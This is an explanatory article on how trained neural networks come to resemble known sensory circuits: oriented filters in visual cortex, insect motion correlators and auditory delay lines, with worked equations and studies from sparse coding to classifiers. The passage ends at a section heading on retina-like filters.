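# Trained artificial networks that rediscover circuits known from sensory neuroscience

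## Three sensory circuits, and what it means for a network to rediscover one

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many numbers that a training procedure adjusts, rather than on rules that a programmer writes. Researchers who train such networks to process images, movement or sound sometimes find parts inside them that resemble circuits already known from animals. Convergence means that a network and a nervous system arrive at similar parts or computations even though nobody fitted the network to recordings from the animal. Most known cases involve three circuits. Neurons in the visual cortex of mammals filter the image for edges and stripes of one orientation. Neurons in the insect visual system compare neighbouring points over time to detect motion, and neurons in the auditory brainstem compare the arrival times of a sound at the two ears.

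A network consists of units, each of which holds one number at a time. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, often one that sets negative sums to zero:

$$y = \max\left(0, \sum_i w_i x_i + b\right)$$

The weights $w_i$ and the offset $b$ usually start at random or nearly random values. Training requires a task and a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. For a motion task, the loss might be the squared difference between the true speed of a scene and the network's estimate. The training program calculates how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. This method is called gradient descent, and a typical run repeats the step many thousands of times. The procedure uses no information about brains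 unless the designer builds some anatomy into the network's layout beforehand.

Here, "neuron" means a biological cell and "unit" means a component of an artificial network. Both have a receptive field, which is the region and pattern of input that drives them. Both also have tuning, which is how their response varies with one property of the stimulus, such as orientation or direction of motion.

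### Oriented filters in the visual cortex

Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single neurons in the visual cortex of cats while moving bars and edges of light across a screen. Many neurons fired only when the bar had a particular orientation. Some of these, which they named simple cells, have receptive fields divided into long parallel strips. Light on the excitatory strips raises the cell's firing rate, and light on the others lowers it. A bar that fits an excitatory strip makes the cell fire strongly, but a bar at right angles to the strips crosses all of them and their effects cancel. Complex cells also prefer one orientation, but they respond wherever the bar falls within the receptive field.

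The usual mathematical summary of a simple cell's receptive field is the Gabor filter, a sine-wave grating under a bell-shaped window:

$$g(x,y) = \exp\left(-\frac{x'^2 + \gamma^2 y'^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\cos\left(\frac{2\pi x'}{\lambda} + \varphi\right)$$

Here $x' = x\cos\theta + y\sin\theta$ and $y' = -x\sin\theta + y\cos\theta$ are the image coordinates rotated by the angle $\theta$, which sets the preferred orientation. The wavelength $\lambda$ sets the width of the stripes, $\sigma$ the size of the window, and $\gamma$ how elongated the window is. The phase $\varphi$ determines whether the filter has a stripe at its centre ($\varphi = 0$) or an edge ($\varphi = 90°$). The filter's response is the sum over all points of the image multiplied by $g$.

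A crude version fits on a grid of three by three pixels, with weights of −1, 2 and −1 in the left, middle and right columns. A bright vertical bar in the middle column gives 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. A horizontal bar in the middle row gives −1 + 2 − 1 = 0.

The formula describes what a simple cell responds to, but not how the cell comes to respond that way. Hubel and Wiesel proposed a wiring scheme to explain this. Cells in the lateral geniculate nucleus, the relay between eye and cortex, have round receptive fields, and a simple cell could get its elongated strips by adding up inputs from several of them whose fields lie along a line. A unit in the first layer of an image network gets its input directly from the pixels, so it can have a perfect Gabor receptive field even though nothing in the network corresponds to the row of geniculate cells.

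### The correlator and reverse-phi

In the 1950s the biologist Bernhard Hassenstein and the physicist Werner Reichardt measured how a beetle turns when the pattern around it moves, and worked back from its behaviour to a model of motion detection. The Hassenstein-Reichardt correlator takes its input from two neighbouring points, A and B. Let the signal at each point be its contrast: positive when the point is brighter than average, negative when it is darker, zero when it is average grey. The correlator multiplies the delayed signal from A by the undelayed signal from B, and subtracts the mirror-image product:

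$$R(t) = A(t-\tau)\,B(t) - A(t)\,B(t-\tau)$$

Neurons cannot store a signal and release it intact after a fixed interval, so more realistic versions replace the pure delay with a pair of filters. Fitzgerald and Clark, in *Nonlinear circuits for naturalistic visual motion estimation*, use a low-pass filter $f$, whose output lags behind its input, and a high-pass filter $g$, which responds quickly to change:

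$$R(t) = (f * V_1)(t)\,(g * V_2)(t) - (g * V_1)(t)\,(f * V_2)(t)$$

$V_1$ and $V_2$ are the two photoreceptor signals, and the asterisk stands for convolution, which here means running a signal through a filter. In their simulations, $f(t) = t\,e^{-t/\tau}$ with $\tau$ = 20 milliseconds, and $g$ is the derivative of $f$.

In a numerical example of the pure-delay version, the delay is one time step, a bright spot counts as +1, and a dark spot counts as −1. Each row below shows one spot at step 1 and one at step 2.

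| Step 1 | Step 2 | A delayed × B | A × B delayed | Output at step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bright at A | bright at B | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| bright at B | bright at A | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| dark at A | dark at B | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| bright at A | dark at B | −1 | 0 | −1 |

A positive output signals motion from A to B, whether the spot is bright or dark. In the last row, the spot also moves from A to B but changes from bright to dark on the way, and the output is negative, as it would be for motion from B to A.

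In an illusion called reverse-phi, a pattern that steps to the right and swaps light and dark at every step appears to drift to the left. *Motion Perception Human Psychophysics* (2013) credits Stuart Anstis with discovering the illusion in 1970. Virtually every animal that perceives apparent motion is susceptible to it, according to *Method and software for using m-sequences to characterize parallel components*.

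Leonhardt, Meier and colleagues (2017), in *Neural mechanisms underlying sensitivity to reverse-phi motion in the fly*, tethered fruit flies on an air-supported ball surrounded by screens. The flies turned in the same direction as an ordinary stepping grating. When the stripes flipped contrast at each step, the flies turned the opposite way at low speeds. At high speeds, depending on the width of the stripes, they turned in the grating's true direction again.

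Reverse-phi is a useful test because it depends on combining a bright signal with a dark one. If a detector kept light and dark in completely separate channels, the light channel in the last row of the table would contain a spot at A and nothing at B, and its product would be zero. The fly has separate detectors for light edges (the T4 cells) and dark edges (the T5 cells), yet it still perceives the illusion. Leonhardt and colleagues attribute this to imperfect separation. In their model, 10% of the raw brightness signal leaks past the filter that precedes the split, which is enough to let each channel respond to changes of the opposite sign.

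Another odd property of the correlator is that its average response to a drifting grating depends on how many stripes pass per second rather than on how fast they move. Neurons and behaviour in several species show the same dependence, according to Clark and Fitzgerald (2024) in *Optimization in Visual Motion Estimation*. But the correlator fails to predict some other responses. Because it multiplies signals in pairs, its average output depends only on correlations between two points in space and time. Fitzgerald and Clark review experiments with flickering patterns that contain correlations among three points but none between pairs. Flies turn in response to these patterns, although the correlator predicts that they should not. T4 cells also take input from more than two points. In human vision, van Santen and Sperling (1984) found that their results supported a modified correlator and ruled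 out Reichardt's original one.

### The motion energy model

On a plot of position against time, a moving spot traces a slanted line whose slope depends on the spot's speed. The motion energy model, introduced in 1985 and now standard in work on mammals, treats detecting motion as detecting this slant. Its filters can be Gabor filters with time in place of one of the spatial dimensions.

For each direction the model uses two filters, $F_1$ and $F_2$, with the same slant but a quarter of a cycle apart, like a sine and a cosine. It squares their outputs and adds them:

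$$E = (I * F_1)^2 + (I * F_2)^2$$

where $I$ is the image over space and time. A single slanted filter gives an output that swings between positive and negative as a grating drifts past. The sum of the two squares stays steady, because $\sin^2 + \cos^2 = 1$. The last step subtracts the energy for the opposite direction.

This looks like a different computation from the correlator's, and for certain filters it has the same result. Write $a$ and $b$ for the undelayed signals from A and B, and $a'$ and $b'$ for the delayed ones. The simplest slanted filters add or subtract a signal from one point and a signal from the other point at a different time:

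$$E_{A \to B} = (a' + b)^2 + (a - b')^2$$
$$E_{B \to A} = (a' - b)^2 + (a + b')^2$$

Multiply these out and subtract. The plain squares appear in both lines and cancel, and what remains is

$$E_{A \to B} - E_{B \to A} = 4\,(a'b - ab')$$

which is four times the correlator's output. So the energy model must give reverse-phi too, and it does: for the bright-then-dark pair, $a' = 1$ and $b = -1$, so the energy from A to B is 0, the energy from B to A is 4, and the difference is −4. More generally, Clark and Fitzgerald point out that any motion energy model is a sum of correlators.

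But the equivalence breaks if negative values are set to zero just before the final subtraction, as many units in trained networks would do. The correlator's product of −1 then becomes 0 and the illusion disappears, while the energy model still gives −4 because its two signals are never negative.

### Delay lines and coincidence detectors

A sound from the right reaches the right ear slightly before the left. This interaural time difference (ITD) is at most a little over half a millisecond in humans. In 1948 the psychologist Lloyd Jeffress proposed a brain circuit that represents this difference by the position of the most active neuron in a row. Nerve fibres from the two ears run towards each other along the row. The further a signal travels along its fibre, the later it arrives, so the fibres act as delay lines. Each neuron is a coincidence detector, which responds most when its two inputs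 arrive together. The inputs coincide at the neuron where the difference between the internal delays cancels the difference between the ears.

For example, a click might reach the right ear at time 0 and the left ear 200 microseconds later. Each neuron in a row of five has two delays, one for each ear, that add up to 400 microseconds.

| Neuron | Delay from left ear (µs) | Delay from right ear (µs) | Left signal arrives (µs) | Right signal arrives (µs) |
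|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 0 | 600 | 0 |
| 2 | 300 | 100 | 500 | 100 |
| 3 | 200 | 200 | 400 | 200 |
| 4 | 100 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| 5 | 0 | 400 | 200 | 400 |

Neuron 4 gets both signals at 300 microseconds and responds most. For ears 20 centimetres apart and sound travelling at 343 metres per second, simple geometry puts the source about 20 degrees to the right of straight ahead. The direction of a steady tone can be ambiguous. If its waveform repeats every 600 microseconds, the signals at neuron 1 are one full cycle apart, so they also line up, and the circuit needs other frequencies to determine the direction.

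Mathematically, each neuron in Jeffress's circuit multiplies the signal from one ear by a shifted copy of the signal from the other and adds up the products over time, which gives the cross-correlation of the two signals at one delay. The fly's motion detector does much the same with light from two points, but it uses only one delay and its mirror image instead of a row of delays.

The model also needs a rule for estimating the interaural time difference (ITD) from activity in the row of neurons. *Decoding neural responses to temporal cues for sound localization* (Goodman, Benichoux and Brette, 2013) distinguishes a strong version, in which the most active neuron in each frequency band indicates the ITD, from a weaker one, which uses the whole pattern of activity. The model is well supported in barn owls but disputed in mammals.

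### Four levels of match

There are at least four ways in which a network might match one of these circuits:

- Behaviour. Give the network and the animal the same test stimuli and compare the outputs. Does the network's motion estimate change sign under reverse-phi?
- Tuning. Vary one property of the stimulus, record a single unit, and lay its response curve beside a neuron's.
- Wiring. Compare which units feed which, with what sign and what delay.
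- Interventions. Silence or remove corresponding parts and compare what changes.

These levels of evidence concern two systems, and they only partly overlap with the levels used to describe a single system. Clark and Fitzgerald describe single systems using a scheme from David Marr and Tomaso Poggio. It starts with how a computation is useful to the animal, moves through the algorithm and its processing steps, and ends with the biological mechanism. They add that the processing steps are often neglected, although one algorithm can usually be implemented in many ways.

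The two motion models show that a match at one level can imply little about the next. Suppose an animal uses the correlator and a network has learned the energy model, with filters for which the identity holds. Their outputs will differ only by a factor of four for every stimulus, so their behaviour would match perfectly on reverse-phi, gratings of every speed and natural films.

The two systems have different tuning one step before the output. If a single bright spot flashes at B and nothing appears at A, both of the correlator's products are zero. In the energy model, each direction's signal is 1 at the moment of the flash, and subtracting one from the other then gives zero. The network therefore contains units that respond to a stationary flash, while the animal has no such neurons at that stage.

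Emerson, Bergen and Adelson (1992), in *Directionally Selective Complex Cells and the Computation of Motion Energy*, used this kind of difference to tell the models apart in the cat's visual cortex, seven years after Bergen and Adelson had proposed the energy model. They showed anaesthetised cats a display of 16 adjacent bars, each of which turned light, dark or grey at random every 16 milliseconds. From each neuron's firing, they calculated its response to single bars and the interaction between two bars, which is the response to the pair minus the sum of the responses to each bar alone. If the neuron works like the correlator, a plot of the interaction against the distance and time between the bars should form a checkerboard, with equal positive and negative patches for the two directions. The energy model before its final subtraction gives a slanted ridge with a trough on either side.

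The neurons showed the slanted ridge, but they also responded to single bars, unlike the output stage of either model. Emerson and colleagues concluded that direction-selective complex cells match the energy model at the stage before it subtracts the two directions, and don't match the correlator at any stage. They had only five direction-selective cells, and while four looked alike, one deviated from a pure squaring operation. The match in tuning was also incomplete, since the cell they analysed in most detail responded to single bars over a wider area than the model did. They had to line up at least four copies of the model's filters to reproduce that area, so even a good match in tuning did not determine the number of inputs.

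Two systems can also have identical tuning but different wiring. In the imaginary case above, the output unit has the same tuning in both systems, but its signal comes from multiplication in the animal and from squaring in the network. Clark and Fitzgerald give a more biological example. In the Barlow-Levick model, which came from recordings in the rabbit retina, a delayed inhibitory signal suppresses the response to motion in the wrong direction. One of the correlator's two multipliers instead amplifies the response to motion in the right direction. The two mechanisms are equivalent to a first approximation, even though the delayed input has the opposite sign in each.

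Interventions reveal differences that do not show in the outputs of the intact systems. A stationary flash at B produces an output of zero in both the intact correlator and the intact energy model. When the half of each that prefers motion from B to A is removed, the same flash still produces zero in the correlator but produces 1 in the energy model. Even systems with the same wiring can respond differently to an intervention, because a list of connections does not specify the signals they carry. A correlator whose delay has shrunk to zero keeps all its connections, but its two products are identical, so its output is always zero. Silencing half of it would make it respond to simultaneous flashes but would not change its direction selectivity, because it has none.

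The evidence from interventions in the fly is good. Leonhardt and colleagues gave flies a gene that blocks the output of T4 and T5 cells when the temperature rises, warmed them from 25 to 34 °C, and compared them with flies that carried only half of the genetic construct. They concluded that T4 and T5 are necessary for all aspects of reverse-phi behaviour. A network unit can respond to moving edges exactly as a T4 cell does, but researchers still need to test whether the network's motion estimate depends on that unit.

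Researchers usually compare trained networks with animals to learn about the animals. Clark and Fitzgerald argue that if training a network for a task produces a feature that the animal also has, that is a compelling reason to think the feature helps with the task, though they caution that many other tasks and constraints might have produced it too. Inference from animals to networks has had less attention. Neuroscientists have spent decades working out what the parts of these three circuits do and how they do it, and it would save a great deal of work if their explanations also held for networks. When a network matches an animal at one of the four levels, how much of the explanation of the animal's circuit can we justifiably apply to the network?

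## Gabor-like filters in networks trained on natural images

The earliest well-known cases of convergence concern simple cells. By the mid-1990s several groups had trained networks on photographs to try to get receptive fields like those in the visual cortex, with partial success. In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, listed three properties of simple cells' receptive fields to reproduce: they are localised (each covers a small part of the image), oriented, and bandpass (each responds to detail of roughly one scale). Their network was the first to learn a complete set of filters with all three properties, and other researchers soon got similar filters from networks with quite different objectives.

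### Sparse coding

Olshausen and Field's network describes a small patch of a photograph as a weighted sum of patterns:

$$I(x,y) \approx \sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

The patterns $\phi_i$, or basis functions, are the same for every patch. The coefficients $a_i$ are the activities of the units, and they change from patch to patch. Olshausen and Field conjectured that natural images have a sparse structure, meaning that a few patterns from a large set are enough to describe any one image. They turned this into a cost for the network to minimise:

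$$E = \sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y)-\sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)\Big]^2 + \lambda\sum_i S\!\left(\frac{a_i}{\sigma}\right)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes spreading activity over many units, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. The constant $\sigma$ only sets the scale of the activities. They used $\log(1+x^2)$ for the penalty $S$, and two other functions gave qualitatively similar results.

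For two units with $\sigma = 1$, the penalty is $2\ln 2 \approx 1.39$ if both have an activity of 1, but $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ if one has an activity of $\sqrt{2}$ and the other has an activity of 0. The sum of the squared activities is 2 in both cases.

Training alternates between inference and learning. During inference the patterns stay fixed, and the network finds the best activities for one patch. These are the values at which the following equation comes to rest, with a factor of 2 absorbed into $\lambda$:

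$$\dot a_i = b_i - \sum_j C_{ij}\,a_j - \frac{\lambda}{\sigma}\,S'\!\left(\frac{a_i}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $b_i = \sum_{x,y}\phi_i I$ measures how well the patch matches pattern $i$, and $C_{ij} = \sum_{x,y}\phi_i\phi_j$ measures how much patterns $i$ and $j$ overlap. Units with similar patterns therefore suppress each other, and the last term pulls every activity towards zero. If two patterns could both account for the same edge, the better match tends to suppress the other. This competition matters most when the code has more patterns than the images have effective dimensions. Olshausen and Field later examined this case in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997).

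Learning then changes the patterns. If $\hat I$ is the network's reconstruction of the patch and $\eta$ is a small learning rate,

$$\Delta\phi_i(x,y) = \eta\,\big\langle a_i\,[\,I(x,y)-\hat I(x,y)\,]\big\rangle$$

where the angle brackets stand for an average over patches. Each active unit adds to its pattern a little of whatever the reconstruction missed. Olshausen and Field also kept rescaling the patterns so that every unit's activity had the same variance. Without this step the network could cheat by shrinking the activities and enlarging the patterns to compensate.

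The training images were ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest, each 512 by 512 pixels. Coarse variation in brightness accounts for most of the variance in such scenes, so a filter first boosted the finer detail (whitening) and removed the very finest. The network started with 192 random patterns and learned from patches of 16 by 16 pixels. It updated the patterns after every 100 patches and reached a stable solution after about 400,000.

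Nearly all the final patterns were localised, oriented and bandpass. A pattern $\phi_i$ is what a unit contributes to the reconstruction, whereas physiologists measure which inputs drive a cell. Olshausen and Field therefore also measured their units' responses to single spots at every position, and found receptive fields very similar to the patterns. These fields had an average bandwidth of 1.1 octaves (an octave is a doubling of spatial frequency), compared with about 1.5 in simple cells. Their length was 1.3 times their width, compared with about twice in simple cells.

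To test where the filters' shapes came from, Olshausen and Field trained the network on artificial images with a known sparse structure. It learned single pixels from images built from a few bright pixels, gratings that filled the patch from images built from a few gratings, and Gabor functions from images built from Gabor functions. The algorithm therefore has no built-in bias towards Gabor filters, and the ones it learns from photographs must come from structure in the photographs.

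The other control was principal component analysis, which finds the patterns that capture the most variance and makes the coefficients uncorrelated. On natural images, it produced patterns that spanned the whole patch, and most of them did not resemble any known receptive field in the cortex.

### Independent component analysis

Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, also treated each patch as a sum of patterns, but their objective was statistical independence. Two units are independent if knowing the activity of one gives no information about the other's, which is a stricter condition than zero correlation. Many sets of filters produce uncorrelated outputs, including the patch-wide waves of principal component analysis and tiny centre-surround spots, so requiring zero correlation does not single out oriented edges.

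In their network, a matrix $W$ of filters turns a patch $\mathbf{x}$ into outputs $\mathbf{u} = W\mathbf{x}$, and a logistic function squashes each output to a value $y_i = 1/(1+e^{-u_i})$ between 0 and 1. Training maximises the joint entropy of these squashed outputs, which roughly means spreading them as evenly as possible over their range. The update rule is

$$\Delta W \propto \big(\mathbb{1} + (1-2\mathbf{y})\,\mathbf{u}^{T}\big)\,W$$

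where $\mathbb{1}$ is the identity matrix. The filters stop changing when the average of $(2y_i-1)\,u_j$ is zero for every pair of different units. Since $2y_i-1$ is a squashed copy of $u_i$, the rule removes correlations between each output and a nonlinear function of every other output. That makes it sensitive to structure in the images that ordinary correlations miss.

Bell and Sejnowski trained 144 filters on 17,595 patches of 12 by 12 pixels, cut from four scenes with trees and leaves. The filters were localised and mostly oriented. Their outputs were sparse, although the training objective had no explicit sparseness term. One measure of sparseness is excess kurtosis, $\langle u^4\rangle/\langle u^2\rangle^2-3$, which is zero for a bell curve and positive for a distribution with a sharp peak and long tails. It averaged 10.04 for the outputs of these filters and 3.74 for those of the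 principal components.

Both objectives favor sparseness. Bell and Sejnowski point out that using their logistic function amounts to assuming that the independent components have long-tailed distributions, so their choice of nonlinearity introduced a preference for sparseness.

Most of the filters were also very thin edge detectors, while simple cells in the cortex cover several octaves of spatial frequency. This is partly because thin filters are small, so it takes more of them to tile a patch. But when Bell and Sejnowski ran their algorithm on Olshausen's photographs, with his preprocessing, it learned Gabor-like patterns at several scales, much like his. Some of the difference between their results and Olshausen's therefore came from how the researchers prepared the images.

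### Filters from a task with labels

Both of these methods try to represent the image itself, whereas an image classifier is trained to predict a label. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained the network now known as AlexNet on about 1.2 million photographs, each with one of 1,000 labels such as a breed of dog or a type of vehicle. The loss measured only how well the network predicted the label, with no term for sparseness, independence or reconstruction.

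AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters of 11 by 11 pixels across three colour channels. During training, many became oriented gratings that fade towards the edge of the window, and others became coloured blobs. The network ran on two graphics processors with limited communication between them, which led the filters on one to become largely colourless and those on the other mostly coloured.

Gabor-like filters also emerge in networks trained with other objectives. *Harmonics of Learning* (Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues, 2023) lists examples from networks trained to classify images, to keep their responses stable over time, and to predict the next frame of a video.

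AlexNet's small receptive fields, one part of its match with the cortex, were set by its designers before training. The first layer is convolutional, which means that the network applies each filter to one small window of the image at a time. Training determined only the filter's pattern within that window. This design matters because Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, note that fully connected networks, in which every first-layer unit receives input from every pixel, don't develop localised filters when trained to classify images unless researchers add special measures such as pruning.

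### Why different objectives give similar filters

Brito and Gerstner (2016), in *Nonlinear Hebbian learning as a unifying principle in receptive field formation*, found a common core in many of these methods. In Hebbian learning, a connection grows stronger when the units at both of its ends are active together. Brito and Gerstner showed that sparse coding, independent component analysis and several models of synaptic plasticity all change a unit's weights $\mathbf{w}$ by a rule of the form

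$$\Delta\mathbf{w} \propto \mathbf{x}\,f(\mathbf{w}^{T}\mathbf{x})$$

plus some constraint on the overall size of the weights. In sparse coding with one unit, the nonlinear function $f$ comes from how the unit responds to its input. In independent component analysis the unit is linear and the nonlinearity comes from the learning rule. Either way, the unit climbs towards the weights that maximise the average of $F(\mathbf{w}^{T}\mathbf{x})$, where $F$ is the integral of $f$.

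They then tried ten different functions $f$ on whitened patches of natural images. Seven produced localised, oriented filters. The exceptions were the linear function, which does not favour any filter over another on whitened images, and two functions that were symmetric around zero. Reversing the sign of any of the seven successful functions produced random-looking filters, because learning then favoured the least long-tailed output rather than the most long-tailed. Network size and image preprocessing affected filter shapes more than the choice among suitable functions did.

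A broad class of learning rules finds filters whose outputs are usually near zero and occasionally large, and in photographs those filters are localised edge detectors. An edge is a sum of many sine waves of different wavelengths that line up at the same place. Correlations between pairs of pixels depend only on how strong each wave is, not on where the waves line up. Shifting the waves at random removes the edges and makes the image look like noise but leaves the pairwise correlations unchanged, so a method needs higher-order statistics to find edges. Olshausen and Field report that principal component analysis gives identical-looking patterns for natural images and for images scrambled this way.

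This analysis does not directly cover a classifier. Ingrosso and Goldt built a small labelled task in which they could control the statistics exactly. They drew a smoothly varying random image $z$ of 28 by 28 pixels and passed each pixel through a saturating function:

$$x_{ij} = \frac{\psi(g\,z_{ij})}{Z(g)}$$

where $Z(g)$ keeps the variance at 1. When the gain $g$ is large, most pixels end up near one of two extreme values, with sharp borders between light and dark regions. When it is small, the image stays blurry and its statistics remain close to Gaussian, which means that pairwise correlations describe them completely. The network had to say whether an image came from a class with fine texture or a class with coarse texture.

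A fully connected network with 100 hidden units classified more than 98% of the sharp-edged images correctly. About half of its units developed localised receptive fields, and the others learned wave-like patterns across the whole image. Ingrosso and Goldt then trained the same network, with the same labels, on Gaussian images with exactly the same pairwise correlations. It was almost as accurate, but none of its units became localised. This control shows that the higher-order statistics of the sharp-edged images caused the localisation.

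Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, worked out the mechanism for a single unit on this kind of task. Early in training, its weights follow the equation

$$\frac{2}{\tau}\frac{d\mathbf{w}}{dt} \approx h\!\left(\frac{\Sigma_1\mathbf{w}}{\sqrt{\mathbf{w}^{T}\Sigma_1\mathbf{w}}}\right)-(\Sigma_0+\Sigma_1)\,\mathbf{w}$$

where $\Sigma_0$ and $\Sigma_1$ are the pairwise correlations in the two classes. The second term only limits how large the weights can get. Their shape depends on the function $h$, which acts on each position separately and whose own shape depends on the distribution of pixel values.

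Suppose the inputs to $h$ at two positions are 0.5 and 0.1. If $h$ is linear, its outputs have the same ratio of five to one. If $h(a) = a + a^3$, they are 0.625 and 0.101, and the ratio rises to 6.2. A region that starts with slightly larger weights then increases its lead at each step, and the receptive field shrinks to one place. Lufkin and colleagues show that $h$ curves upwards like this when pixel values have sufficiently negative excess kurtosis, as they do when most of them lie near two extremes. With sufficiently positive excess kurtosis, the weights become waves. The equation predicted the exact position of the final peak in 26 of 28 simulations with random starting points.

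This condition applies to the pixel values, whereas sparse coding and independent component analysis select filters whose outputs have long tails. The two accounts also make different predictions. A network trained on Lufkin and colleagues' discrimination task needs data with negative excess kurtosis to learn localised filters, but independent component analysis still learned them from artificial data with an excess kurtosis of 7.66. Localised filters can evidently arise in more than one way, and Lufkin and colleagues suggest studying the discrepancy next in natural images. Their model also produces no preference for orientation, so it explains only one of the three properties on Olshausen and Field's list.

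Marchetti and colleagues approached the problem through symmetry. In a one-dimensional image of $d$ pixels arranged in a ring, a filter with the complex weights $W_g = e^{-2\pi i k g/d}$ traces out a wave with $k$ cycles. Moving the image one step around the ring multiplies the filter's response by a complex number of magnitude one, so the squared magnitude of the response, $|W\mathbf{x}|^2$, is the same wherever the pattern is. The real and imaginary parts of the wave are a cosine and a sine, so $|W\mathbf{x}|^2$ is the same sum of two squares that keeps the motion energy model's output steady.

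Their theorem goes in the other direction. If the output of a network of a suitable kind doesn't change when its input undergoes any of a group of transformations, such as shifts or rotations, then its weights must be the waves that belong to that group. This is a reason to expect wave-like filters in any system that has to recognise things regardless of position. But their proof needs complex weights, which few networks have, and its waves extend over the whole input. They say the theory doesn't cover localised filters such as Gabors. So far, separate theories account for a Gabor filter's wave and the window that localises it.

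### Five algorithms and the macaque

In 2011 Saxe, Bhand and colleagues, in *Unsupervised learning models of primary cortical receptive fields and receptive field plasticity*, compared each of five learning algorithms with the same recordings from macaque monkeys. The algorithms were sparse coding, independent component analysis, a sparse autoencoder (a network that learns to reproduce its input from a sparse hidden layer), a restricted Boltzmann machine (a probabilistic model with hidden units), and K-means, which sorts image patches into clusters and uses each cluster's average as a filter.

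Saxe and colleagues trained all five algorithms on whitened patches from ten outdoor photographs and compared the distributions of five properties with those in the monkeys. Orientation bandwidth, spatial frequency bandwidth, length and the ratio of length to width agreed reasonably well for every algorithm, but preferred spatial frequency didn't match for any. They concluded that no algorithm was decisively better than the rest.

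They had searched through about 60,000 trained models for the settings that best fitted the recordings, so the results show how closely each algorithm can match the recordings when tuned to them, not how closely it matches without tuning. The study also covered hearing and touch, so as a check they chose the settings using data from one sense and tested them on the other two. The fits were only slightly worse.

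The recordings would help to decide between two objectives, A and B, only if one of them made the observed filters more likely than the other did:

$$\frac{P(\text{Gabor-like filters}\mid A)}{P(\text{Gabor-like filters}\mid B)}$$

If both objectives reliably produce such filters, this ratio is close to 1 and finding them in the cortex gives almost no reason to prefer either objective. The match with sparse coding supports the claim that simple cells suit the statistics of natural scenes. It does not support the stronger claim that the visual cortex minimises Olshausen and Field's cost, because K-means matches about as well and AlexNet learned such filters when trained to name the object in a photograph. Classifiers are also evidence against sparseness being essential, although all five algorithms learn sparse representations.

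The same caution applies when reasoning from the animal to the network. Even if simple cells exist to encode images efficiently, a classifier's Gabor filters need not serve that purpose, since its training did not reward efficient coding.

Changing an animal's visual experience gives a more demanding test than comparing finished filters. Saxe and colleagues simulated an experiment in which kittens wore goggles that let through little except one orientation. Far more of the kittens' cortical neurons than usual came to prefer that orientation, and all five algorithms developed the same bias when trained on a mixture of normal and filtered images. *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes* (Hunt, Dayan and Goodhill, 2013) extended this approach to other kinds of abnormal rearing with three sparse coding models. These results are good evidence that learning from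 experience shapes receptive fields, but much weaker evidence for any one learning objective, since K-means also reproduced the goggle result.

### Where the filters differ from simple cells

The most informative mismatch is in the variety of shapes. In 2002 Dario Ringach described the receptive fields of simple cells in macaques with two numbers, $n_x$ and $n_y$. In the notation of the Gabor formula, they are

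$$n_x = \frac{\sigma}{\lambda}, \qquad n_y = \frac{\sigma}{\gamma\lambda}$$

They give the width and length of the window in units of the wavelength. For a filter with a bright stripe at its centre, the weight half a wavelength to the side is $-e^{-1/(8n_x^2)}$ times the weight at the centre. If $n_x$ is 0.5, the ratio is about −0.61, so the filter has strong dark stripes on both sides. At 0.25 it is −0.14. At 0.1 it is practically zero, and a single bright blob remains.

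Macaques have a fair number of these blob-like cells. Ringach noted that sparse coding and independent component analysis failed to produce them, and Saxe and colleagues found the same gap in all five of their algorithms. Their learned filters lay within the range of the biological data but covered less of it. Martin Rehn and Friedrich Sommer later obtained a fuller range of shapes, including blobs, from a version of sparse coding that limits how many units are active rather than how strongly they respond, so the gap is not a failure of sparse coding in general. The full distribution of shapes can therefore distinguish between versions of a model that all produce Gabor-like filters.

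Another way to find out whether the differences matter is to replace a network's first layer with a model of primary visual cortex. In 2020 Joel Dapello, Tiago Marques and colleagues did this with several image classifiers, keeping the model fixed and training only the layers after it. The model had Gabor filters with parameters drawn from measurements in monkeys, followed by the nonlinear responses of simple and complex cells and by random noise similar to the variability of neurons.

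The hybrid networks were much harder to fool with adversarial perturbations, which are tiny image changes calculated to cause a wrong answer. They improved less on everyday corruptions such as blur, and they lost a little accuracy on clean images. So a learned first layer that looks like visual cortex doesn't work as a substitute for it. The replacement also brought in the nonlinearities and the noise, and the researchers found that all the components contributed to the gain, so the result doesn't show that the monkey's filter shapes are better than the learned ones.

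Researchers have also looked for recurring filters beyond the first layer. Many modern networks use depthwise convolutions, in which each spatial filter acts on only one channel of the previous layer's output and a separate step mixes the channels. This makes the filters easy to inspect at any depth. In 2024 Zahra Babaiee and colleagues sorted millions of them from trained networks and found that most fell into a few clusters, even in deep layers. In 2025 they proposed that most of the filters such networks learn match one of eight, up to changes in scale and offset.

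These families consist mainly of bell-shaped blobs, differences between two such blobs, and their derivatives. Some of the derivatives look like small edge detectors and could be mistaken for Gabor filters on a 7×7-pixel grid. The differences between blobs have a centre of one sign and a surround of the other. Their closest biological counterparts are in the retina and the lateral geniculate nucleus rather than among the simple cells of the cortex.

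## Retina-like filters in a network with a narrow first stage

Ganglion cells, the neurons that carry signals from the retina to the brain, typically have round receptive fields with a centre and a surround. Light on the centre raises the firing rate of an ON cell and light on the surrounding ring lowers it, while OFF cells respond the opposite way. Sharp preferences for orientation become typical only later, in the primary visual cortex. The early layers of an ordinary image classifier learn oriented filters without a round stage before them. Doi and Lewicki point out in *A Theory of Retinal Population Coding* that theories of efficient coding also predict oriented Gabor filters as the best code for natural images, which fits the cortex but not the retina.

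Visual information reaches the brain through the limited number of fibres in the optic nerve, and the cortex then spreads it over a much larger population of neurons. Most classifiers have no such bottleneck near the input.

### Narrowing the retina's output

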